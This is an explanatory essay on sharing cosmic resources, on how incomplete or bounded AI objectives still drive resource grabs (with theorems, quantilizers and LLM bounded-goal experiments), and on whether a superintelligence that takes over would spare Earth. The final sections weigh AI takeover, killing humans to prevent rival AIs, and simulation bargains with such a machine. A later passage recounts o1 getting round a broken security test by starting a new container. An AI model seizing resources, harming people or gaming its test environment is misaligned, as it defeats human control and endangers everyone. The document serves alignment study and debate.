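Bargaining also fails if galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first. Ben has a strong reason to launch immediately, while Ana needs only a few galaxies and has much less reason to hurry. By the time she asks for her share, he may already have taken every galaxy and not need her agreement.

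A race would be bad for Ben too if he had rivals. Suppose ten equally fast groups with linear values each spend 30% of their resources on going faster. Each gets a tenth of the galaxies but only 7% of the possible value. They would each have got 10% if they had agreed on borders in advance. If one group is faster than the others, its values shape most of the universe, whether or not they are good. *A nightwatchman on every probe* lists unconstrained expansion among the serious harms that a single rogue star system could inflict on everyone else, even if space is so easy to defend that nobody has to fear conquest.

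### Bargaining before you know the size of the universe

Similar bargains could happen within one person who is unsure which moral view is right. We can picture the views as delegates in a parliament, each with votes in proportion to how likely that view is to be correct. In 2014, Wei Dai raised a puzzle about what happens if the delegates can trade votes before they know how large the universe is.

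Suppose a linear delegate and a common-sense delegate each have half the votes, and the universe is equally likely to contain 20 billion reachable galaxies or a billion times as many. The common-sense delegate wants a say in decisions and cares about this equally in both cases. The delegates agree to give the common-sense delegate all the votes if the universe is small and 40% if it is vast, which raises its expected share from 50% to 70%. The linear delegate gives up its votes in the small universe, where it stood to gain only about a billionth as much as in the vast one, and its share in the vast one rises from 50% to 60%. This raises its expected value by about a fifth, so both delegates gain.

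We then learn that the universe is small. We never made the deal, but both delegates would have wanted it, so Wei Dai asked whether we should act as if we had. If we should, the linear delegate has no say over the 20 billion galaxies, and we should care much less about leaving them empty.

One person who replied to Wei Dai objected that this would leave us governed by the "dead hand" of our past evidence. They proposed instead that we keep only the contracts our delegates would have made earlier if they had already had today's evidence. The puzzle then disappears, because a linear delegate who knew that the universe was small would not have sold its votes there. But the delegates can no longer insure each other against what they might learn, even though both would have wanted to. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the original argument.

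The argument is more convincing when it applies to separate people who sign real contracts. Ana and Ben could agree today on how to divide the galaxies for each possible answer to an open question, such as how many galaxies aliens have taken. If the answer turned out badly for Ben, he could not complain that he had never agreed to the terms.

### What other people's galaxies are worth to you

So far, Ana and Ben have placed no value on each other's galaxies. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether most people would also place no value on one another's ideal futures, since strong optimisation can magnify small differences in values. Some of his friends would accept the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might also each fill their galaxies with their own version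 and regard the other's galaxies as wasted.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that only you should control the future, and only as you are now, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith explores this view without endorsing it, and he expects that many people would create a far better future than a machine that only made paperclips. But he points out that nobody has adequately defended the usual reassurance that people would come to share much the same values if they reflected for long enough.

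*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that reassurance too. It compares people whose moral views are similar today to two walkers who set out from the same place, each in any direction. They will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Much of today's moral agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, so that agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them.

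One commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a discussion thread that includes replies to Carlsmith, objected that if other people's values were such a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for those already alive, yet people are probably better off in a world of eight billion than in one of 800 million. Another commenter replied that we can learn little from ordinary life about what would happen if one person could rebuild the galaxies. The reply seems right, because people who trade and share a planet can benefit each other even if they would want very different things if they had unlimited power.

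If your values are satiable, you can live happily even if you find other people's futures worthless, provided that those people leave you alone. Carlsmith's question matters much more if your values are linear. With an equal share among eight billion people, you would control 2.5 galaxies, and if everyone else's were worthless to you, you would get one eight-billionth of what you wanted. But if a stranger's galaxy were worth 1% as much to you as one of your own, everyone else's galaxies together would be worth as much to you as 200 million of your own. Nearly all the value you got from the future would then come from other people's choices, so you would gain far more by raising that 1% slightly than by doubling your own share.

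### Rules for sharing out the galaxies

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests working towards an international understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that makes it clearly illegal to claim resources just by seizing them. It also suggests designing another way to allocate them, in case space stops being treated as a commons once its resources become very valuable.

One option is to auction the galaxies. If people spent all of the world's $400 trillion of wealth on the 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $20,000. *If stars were given out today* calculates how many each person would get if stars were divided in proportion to current wealth. People with less than $10,000 make up 39.5% of the population and own 0.5% of the wealth, so they would get about 3% of a galaxy each. Elon Musk, with $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 20 million galaxies.

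*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 reply to a scenario about the future of AI, objects to outcomes like the one in that scenario. By the reply's account, the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of the cosmos, and some people buy up other people's galaxies.

Three percent of a galaxy is still billions of stars, so someone content with one solar system could object only on grounds of fairness or power. On an impartial linear view, the concern is instead how the owners use their galaxies. People with satiable values would stop bidding early and leave most galaxies to people with linear wishes, altruistic or not. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear wishes as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, about 1% of the linear bidders would be, and with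 average wealth they would buy about 1% of the galaxies that went to linear bidders.

Equal shares would give everyone 2.5 galaxies to keep or sell. People like Ana could sell most of theirs to people like Ben. The bargain would be much the same as before, except that billions of people would be paid instead of a few. But some might sell too cheaply and leave their descendants with nothing.

*Georgism in Space* (Harsimony, 2022) discusses an alternative that would avoid this. Owners would pay a tax on the value of their cosmic land, which would fund a dividend for every citizen. Ana could then live on the dividend without owning a galaxy. Harsimony warns that a heavy tax would slow settlement, but rewarding settlement too much would also slow growth by drawing too much capital into expansion.

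A civilisation could also set aside half the galaxies as a permanent reserve. Ana would lose almost nothing, while people with linear values would lose half of what they could have had. Chloe wouldn't be satisfied, because suffering and monocultures could still exist in the other half. If later generations could open the reserve, it would only delay settlement.

Delay might lose little value even on a linear view. Suppose the expansion of the universe carries four galaxies a year out of reach. Waiting 1,000 years would lose 4,000 galaxies, or one part in five million of the total. If the extra time improved the use of the rest by a thousandth of 1%, the gain would be 50 times the loss. But this holds only if nobody breaks the agreement and launches early.

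| Rule | Ana (satiable) | Ben (linear) | Chloe (whole-universe criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | Nothing, if others take it all | Excellent if he is fastest, terrible otherwise | Needs every settler's cooperation |
| Auction | Near her ceiling, if she can afford a little | Depends on his wealth | Can make her criteria a condition of sale |
| Equal shares with trade | Near her ceiling, and paid for the rest | Buys from people like Ana, competes with other linear buyers | Must buy a promise from every owner |
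| Half in permanent reserve | Near her ceiling | At most 0.5 | Protects only half the universe |
| Delay of 1,000 years | Little loss, if life is good meanwhile | Loses one part in five million | More time to agree on restrictions |

Several writers doubt that any system of ownership would last long enough to matter. *On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies to a huge lack of imagination. In *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law in a world with superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not historically survived changes on that scale.

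This gives Ana less reason to accept the bargain. Under an equal split, she and Ben have equal resources to defend themselves, but once she has sold all but 1,000 of her galaxies, he has 20 million times as many as she does. Unless her galaxies are easy to defend or someone else enforces the deal, she should keep far more of them than her values require.

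## Giving a machine a list of criteria instead of a quantity

Chloe's safeguards would have to go with the settlers, and in practice a machine would probably apply them. Its designer could give it a list of criteria to meet without telling it to produce as much as possible of something. There are two reasons to favour this approach, though both are weaker than they look. A long list covers more of what people value than a single measure does, and a machine that has met every criterion should not need another galaxy.

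### What happens to a missing criterion

People who write contracts have long faced a similar difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract and notes that contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps unavoidably. A contract with a builder need not forbid him to take bricks from the house next door, because he knows the law and what people expect, but a machine that works only from its list has no such knowledge to draw on.

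Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of the harm an incomplete objective can cause. The state of the world has *L* attributes, such as happiness, freedom and variety. The designer's utility *U* rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, measures the resources a state uses, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine's objective depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them. The machine changes the world step by step, raising its objective towards the highest value it can reach.

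If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the machine's objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final. The machine could therefore destroy freedom without disliking it, if freedom uses resources that could produce more of something else.

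The main theorem gives two conditions under which the machine eventually pushes the designer's utility down to any given level, however low. The first is that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. The second is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: without compactness, some incomplete objectives do not guarantee such a loss, however far the missing attributes can fall. Compactness holds, for example, if resource use and utility each add up across attributes, raising any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and each further unit of resources put into the same attribute adds less utility, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

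Suppose a designer cares about happiness *h* and freedom *f*, and her utility is 2 − 2⁻ʰ − 2⁻ᶠ. Both start at 4, and their sum cannot exceed 10. She tells the machine to maximise happiness.

| Happiness | Freedom | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −3 | −6.00 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

At first the machine uses spare resources and the world improves. Once they run out, it can raise happiness only by reducing freedom, and the losses soon exceed the gains. Freedom below zero here means something like active oppression. If freedom cannot fall that far, utility stops falling at about 1, roughly half of the best possible 1.94. As with the fragility of value, the harm from leaving out a criterion depends on how the criteria combine, and also on how low the omitted one can fall.

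Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more familiar example, a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total utility of 20, whereas devoting everything to the two named attributes gives about 14.1. In their simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers name.

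The theorem still applies if the designer names 49 of 50 criteria, because the machine can improve those 49 by taking resources from the fiftieth. Its weakest assumption is that all the criteria compete for resources. If people can be very happy only when they are free, a machine that maximises their happiness has to keep them free, even if freedom is not on its list. A longer list also makes it more likely that a missing criterion is linked to one the designer named.

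The theorem requires an objective that always rises, so it does not directly cover a list of thresholds. Suppose the machine's only criterion is happiness of at least 6. It can reach that level with spare resources and leave freedom at 4. But a world with happiness at 6 and freedom at −10 meets the criterion just as well, so the machine has no reason to either lower or protect freedom.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to keep the machine from changing any attribute missing from its objective. Any gain in that objective is then a real gain for the designer. But it is hard to make a machine leave alone a large set of things that nobody has identified.

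The designer could also update the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because a machine could sacrifice an enormous amount of freedom for a tiny gain in happiness before she could react. Her safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the machine wastes nothing, she can do better. At happiness 6 and freedom 4, a little more freedom is worth four times as much to her as a little more happiness. If she changes the objective to freedom, the machine moves the world towards the best possible state, 5 of each, and she can stop it there. This works only if the machine accepts her corrections and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Over the distances between galaxies, she could not react in time.

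### How much a list would have to contain

A designer might instead try to write a list that leaves out nothing important. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this would take an impractical amount of information. They compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective, so it may turn the world into something people would not recognise. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between what these two robots would achieve.

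They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe unless the objective contains a very large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Their framework allows ties between outcomes, so it covers a list of criteria that scores 1 if the world meets it and 0 if not. The designer has to supply at least as many bits as the objective contains about her preferences. A ten-page list of 30,000 characters, at eight bits each, supplies at most 240,000 bits.

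So it matters a lot where else the information could come from. A model that has learned from a large share of everything people have written has far more than 240,000 bits to draw on, but it would also have learned people's disagreements about what to do with the galaxies. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the happiness and freedom example, the designer would benefit from a machine too weak to do more than use up the spare resources.

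### Why a list that can be met still creates demand for resources

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has no reason to make more. But it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always raise the probability of success a little by counting again, inspecting each paperclip, or building more computers to look for mistakes.

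If success is worth 1 and failure 0, raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to the expected value. Nothing in the objective weighs against even this tiny gain, so the machine should use a whole galaxy to get it if necessary. Capping the value of the outcome therefore doesn't limit how much matter the machine can use to approach certainty.

Uncertainty also makes the omitted-attribute theorem apply again. Suppose the machine's criterion is still happiness of at least 6, but its measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that happiness is at least 6 is 99.87% at a reading of 9 and 99.997% at a reading of 10. To maximise that probability, the machine should aim for 10, which lowers freedom from 1 to 0 and the designer's utility from 1.5 to 1. The probability of success always rises with the reading, so it is the kind of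 objective that the theorem covers.

A penalty for using resources would help. Suppose the list requires only that one good society survives, and each planet has an independent 50% chance of failing. With *n* planets, the chance that all of them fail is 2⁻ⁿ. If the machine scores one point for meeting the list and loses a millionth of a point for each planet it uses, it should stop at 19 planets, because a twentieth would lower the risk by less than a millionth. With a penalty of a trillionth of a point, it should stop at 39. But if the dangers are less independent, so that the chance of total failure falls only as 1/*n*, it should stop at 1,000 planets under the first penalty and a million under the second. The right penalty therefore depends on dangers that the designer may not know about.

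Another option is a fixed cap on resources. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing optimisation with satisficing and capping resource use. The paper is about AI in an economy geared to growth, but the two proposals also complement each other for a single machine, because satisficing alone sets no limit on resources. A cap has to cover everything the machine sets in motion, including what other machines do on its behalf.

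The designer could also let the machine stop once the probability of success reaches, say, 99.9%. In a 2011 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong argued that such a machine, called a satisficer, may turn itself into a maximiser. It accepts any plan that meets its threshold, and becoming or building a maximiser is a simple plan that does. This shows only that the rule permits such a plan. Whether the machine chooses it depends on which acceptable plans it finds first, and a designer would want a better safeguard than search order.

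A machine with a list of criteria will not necessarily try to take over galaxies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that resources can become useful to a system for completing its task, but that this depends on the system and its constraints. A machine that looks only a day ahead, or that cannot make plans involving other planets, will not settle them to be more certain of meeting its criteria.

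### Rewarding balance between criteria

If a machine simply adds up its scores on each criterion, it may neglect one criterion to raise another. One plan might score 14 on happiness and 1 on freedom, while another scores 6 on each. The first plan has the higher sum, 15 against 12. Adding the square roots of the scores instead reverses the order, with about 4.7 for the first plan and 4.9 for the second, because the square root is concave and so each further unit on a criterion adds less.

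Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that designers should treat aligning AI with human values as a problem with several objectives. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert later studied how a machine might combine such objectives. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) cites this work for the claim that concave functions reduce the harm described by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

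Soft maximin gives extra weight to whichever criterion is doing worst. One version scores a plan as

−log₂(2^(−*x*₁) + 2^(−*x*₂) + …),

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are its scores on each criterion. The unbalanced plan gets almost exactly 1 and the balanced one gets 5. The result can never exceed the lowest of the individual scores, so a plan with a soft maximin score of 5 must score at least 5 on everything in the formula. Raising happiness from 14 to 1,000 in the unbalanced plan would add practically nothing.

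This guarantee covers only the criteria in the formula. The designer in the happiness and freedom example ranks outcomes as soft maximin does, since her utility falls whenever 2⁻ʰ + 2⁻ᶠ rises. Her machine destroyed freedom because she left it out of the formula, and changing the curve for happiness would not have prevented that. Soft maximin also sets no limit on resources, because raising every criterion always raises the score. Adding up these scores across planets would, as before, favour copies of the best planet.

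*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that could reduce the problem of omission. The machine promotes people's power to pursue a wide variety of goals, so its designer does not have to know which goals people have. The measure of power is risk-averse and gives extra weight to those with the least power. The machine maximises it only "softly", which usually means favouring better options without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that this might be safer than maximising utility directly. The objective would still leave out anything that matters apart from people's power, such as untouched planets, unless people used their power to protect it.

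### Penalties for too much

A living body keeps its temperature and blood sugar close to particular levels, or setpoints, rather than maximising them. Biologists call this homeostasis. A designer could give a machine criteria of this kind, with penalties for exceeding a setpoint as well as for falling short.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to do this with reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. In each step, the reward is the reduction in distance from the setpoint. Moving from 10 units away to 6 earns 4, and overshooting to 10 units on the other side earns nothing. Maximising the total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less, is then equivalent to minimising total deviation from the setpoint. The machine cannot gain by leaving the setpoint to earn a reward for returning, because the later reward counts for less than the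 penalty for leaving. With suitable settings, the reward function is also concave, so the machine avoids risks.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta cite an argument that goals of this kind lower the stakes of each objective, which gives a machine less reason for extreme behaviour. This is true of the quantity with the setpoint. A machine that keeps a planet at 15 degrees has no reason to make it hotter. But "exactly one million paperclips" is also a setpoint, and Bostrom's machine still has a reason to acquire more computers to check its work. Similarly, the machine controlling the planet's temperature could always use another set of mirrors to reduce the remaining fluctuations. Its resource use would need a setpoint or cap as well.

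According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), homeostatic goals are constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise, and the difference can matter mathematically. Suppose an animal has to look for food half the time on average. If its only options are always searching and never searching, it must choose at random to meet the requirement. But a value function that scores gambles by their average value can never rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. Some lists of constraints therefore cannot be rewritten as a value function, at least when they concern averages or probabilities.

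### Choosing a good plan at random

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016, limits how hard a machine optimises. It starts with plans from a source the designer trusts, such as those human experts would propose. The machine ranks these plans by its own objective and picks one at random from the top 1%, or whatever fraction the designer chooses. Within that fraction, it is more likely to pick plans that the source was more likely to produce.

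A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of a trusted source's plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under that source. The expected amount of any kind of harm is therefore at most 100 times what the source would cause, even if nobody thought to list that harm. Suppose one expert plan in a million is a disaster that gets an excellent score. A maximiser would choose it if it scored highest, but the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. The quantilizer's plans may still score almost as high as the maximiser's. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average plan in the top 1% scores 99.5.

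The guarantee weakens with repetition. Over 1,000 independent decisions, a risk of one in 10,000 per decision becomes up to 9.5%. If the designer narrows the choice to the best millionth of plans, the risk could be 100% in a single decision. The loss in quality is also much greater if the value of plans is fat-tailed.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has settled galaxies before, so no source of plans for doing so has a record of safety. A plan that is harmless when a company builds a factory could be disastrous when a machine repeats it on a billion planets. Some experts might also propose building a maximiser, and if such plans scored well, the quantilizer would pick them more often than the experts proposed them.

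### How language models handle bounded goals

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, designed tests of whether AI systems can handle goals with an upper limit, diminishing returns and shared resources. In the later BioBlue experiments, Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave similar tasks to two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current state and its full history of actions and rewards, and answered only with whole numbers.

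In the simplest homeostasis task, the model had to keep a quantity within 10 units of a target. The quantity changed randomly by between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model could add to it but not subtract from it. The model earned one point for each unit it added. Outside the permitted range, it lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target, so it lost 110 points in any step that left the quantity one unit above the range. The random change averages −1, so adding about one unit per step holds the quantity steady, and both models largely succeeded at the task.

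When the models had to manage two such quantities, both failed systematically, although neither quantity affected the other. They pushed one quantity far above its range, and one model added a larger amount at each step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other quantity as it drifted from its target. These failures often came after tens of steps of sensible behaviour, and Pihlakas and colleagues report that the models usually did not recover.

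Another task had no upper limits but gave diminishing returns. The model divided up to ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120, and lost points if the totals drifted apart. By the published formulas, a model that kept them balanced would earn about 337 points from its harvest over 100 steps. Putting everything into one total would earn about 232 and incur more than 24,000 points in penalties for imbalance. Without an extra, explicit hint to balance the totals, both models frequently raised one and neglected the other. The hint improved the results considerably, but some runs still failed after starting well.

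The models also did poorly at harvesting a resource that regrew faster when more of it remained. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, but did not exhaust the supply.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' mistakes resembled those of a machine that maximises a single quantity, so confusion alone does not explain them. They also suggest that some of the runaway behaviour could come from a model copying its own recent actions, so that after adding five units several times in a row, it may add five again. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and the researchers identified many of the failures by reading the logs. The models could not write out their reasoning before answering, and newer systems may do much better. The results are good evidence that these two models could understand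 a bounded goal and still fail to stick to it, but weaker evidence that language models have an underlying tendency to maximise.

Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. They point to a 2022 paper from Anthropic, Claude's developer, that combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in a weighted sum. A large enough gain on one criterion can then make up for any loss on the other, so a system may learn to concentrate on just one. They plan a harder test using goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. If there is only one left shoe, extra right shoes add almost nothing, much as raising one score adds little when it is multiplied by a very low one.

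## A superintelligence that leaves humanity one planet

Suppose every safeguard fails and a machine far more capable than humanity takes the reachable universe for its own purposes, but leaves people the Earth and enough sunlight to live on. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a machine would do this and how much would be lost if it did.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

To use all the Sun's energy, a machine could surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Sparing the Earth would mean leaving a gap. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and by the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The share that the Earth intercepts is

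π(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that keeping people alive takes far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The machine would probably lose much more from delay than from giving up sunlight. It might expand fastest by turning the whole planet into a factory for space probes, which would leave the Earth uninhabitable. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), uses Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would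 the AI kill us?* (2023) that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the machine by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would put one 60-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach, or about 170 billion of its 10²² stars.

The share of resources a superintelligence would have to give up also depends on what it preserves. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping the Earth habitable would take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less. Keeping them only as uploads, which are digital emulations of their brains, would need even less, perhaps a trillionth.

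### How much concern would be enough

Soares argues that a machine with no concern for people would kill them, even though the Sun holds far more energy than all the living things on Earth. The machine could use both, and would have reason to collect the energy in living things as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took. It would also have reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them for ever. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that watching them would take few resources, since several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with keeping that person alive.

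Christiano's main reply is that almost any concern for people would be enough for a superintelligence to leave them a planet, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on each of many goals, such as protecting nature, helping aliens or respecting gods they were fairly sure did not exist. He expects a machine's preferences to be messy too, so he thinks it overconfident to assume that it would care nothing about the civilisation that made it. By the same reasoning, a slight dislike of people could be enough for it to kill them.

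However, even a tiny share of the universe contains a great many stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines a machine that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. It would never give people a star. The reader thinks it would still slow its expansion to keep them alive, because killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. But at Ord's rate, eight million stars pass out of reach in about two minutes. To accept a month's delay to spare people, the machine would have to value each life as much as 21 stars.

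Christiano's argument is therefore stronger if the machine sets aside a share of its resources for each of its goals, as people often do, or if its other goals can be fully satisfied. If its other goals are linear, the machine has to weigh its slight concern for humanity against everything else it could do with the same resources.

### Why cheap is not free

Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is the same fraction. Nobody expects Arnault to send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion payments of that size, and there are far more possible purposes than that to spend them on.

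Some readers replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that people would only be asking the machine to leave them what they already had. Another reader answered that many others could make similar requests, including the earlier AI systems the machine descended from. If 2.2 billion claimants each received as much sunlight as the Earth does, there would be none left. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than some of these replies assume. He argues that if people survived, it would be because the machine cared about them, and that the size of the solar system gives it no reason to care. Christiano could accept this, since his argument also relies on the machine having some concern for people.

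People might instead hope to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have pointed out that a country can gain from trading even with one that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If the first specialises in buns and the second in hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

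But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. If the first could seize the second's land and produce more on it, it might gain more that way than by trading. After cars arrived, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Likewise, a machine would trade with people only if they could use their sunlight to produce more of what the machine wanted than it could produce with the same sunlight.

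Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would settle for a machine that used a few gigawatts and sought no more. He argues that if an AI system escaped into the woods with one solar panel, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of that computer, with a command that revealed the answer. The incident is good evidence that training on hard problems makes systems persistent, but much weaker evidence that they will seek unlimited resources.

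### Caring about the wrong version of people

Even a machine that cared about humans might not preserve anything like the society people would choose. Yudkowsky argues that making a machine care slightly about people is as hard as making it care completely. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, from a 2023 podcast, he compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

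Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People want to preserve nature but also dislike suffering, so with enough power they would probably change nature, for example by anaesthetising animals that insect larvae eat alive. A machine that wanted to preserve humans would have other preferences too, and might want to change humans to fit them. In the comments on his earlier post, Soares says he would not count an optimised facsimile of humanity as survival.

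Suppose the machine defines a human as "a mind that speaks a human language and says it is content". The way to preserve humans that uses the fewest resources might then be to run simple minds on a computer that say they are content. The definition omits every other human attribute, so the machine could sacrifice the rest.

Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that a machine could instead learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter. It would not aim to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone, as it would intelligent octopuses. Such a machine would need to know much less about human values, because people would decide what to do with their planet. It would still need to recognise whose interests matter and which actions count as interference. Leaving people alone might also conflict with keeping them safe, for instance if they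 started to build another superintelligence.

It is also unclear how much a trace of human kindness in a superintelligence would help. A commenter in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, points out that Buddha and Stalin both had human values. Someone fond of dogs might still kill one to feed a starving child, so how a machine treats people depends on how it weighs its concern for them against its other aims.

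### Bargaining with a machine in control

Matolcsi proposes giving a superintelligence a reason to spare people even if it does not care about them. If humanity built a superintelligence that shared its values, and settled much of the universe, humanity could run many simulations of civilisations about to build superintelligences. The simulators would give ten real planets to any simulated machine that seized power but permanently committed itself to leaving people alone. A machine that harmed people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before making the commitment, would get at most a server to run on. A machine that seized power in the real world could not tell whether it was in a simulation, so it might spare the Earth in the hope of a reward.

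Suppose that the machine values planets linearly and thinks it has a probability *p* of being in a simulation. By sparing the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. It should therefore spare the Earth if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If sparing the Earth also delays the machine by a month, ten planets are far too few, and Matolcsi accepts that the reward would have to be much larger. He estimates that even with alien rivals, the machine would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources from a year's delay, and he thinks enough people would contribute to make up for that loss.

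Soares doubts that enough civilisations would succeed to provide the reward. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, worlds in our position succeed about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. Even if every successful world gave away all of its 10²² stars, each failed world would get only about a quarter of a star. Matolcsi replies that the relevant figure is how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, rather than our own chances from today. The machine might also dismiss the idea that it is in a simulation, or kill many people while taking power because speed mattered more to it than the reward.

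Matolcsi concedes that a total utilitarian should reject the bargain. A machine with linear values agrees only if it expects to gain more planets than it gives up. Successful civilisations have to supply the planets it gains, so on average they give up more planets than they save. The bargain makes sense only for people who value the survival of an existing Earth more than the planets they would give up for it. Matolcsi supports it because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

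A machine with satiable goals would be much easier to bargain with. If it cared only about its own survival, it might give nearly the whole universe back to people in exchange for a guarantee of safety.

### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast about the book, Soares calls for an international ban on AI research aimed at superintelligence.

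Greenblatt thinks a takeover by machines would be terrible but would probably leave some people alive. He puts the chance that the machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the machines were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to something so minor. Allowing for stronger motives as well, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. Smaller chances that the machines would want people dead or would kill everyone while taking power bring his estimate of the extinction risk to about 25%. Including deaths in the cases where humanity survives, he expects a takeover to kill about half of everyone alive.

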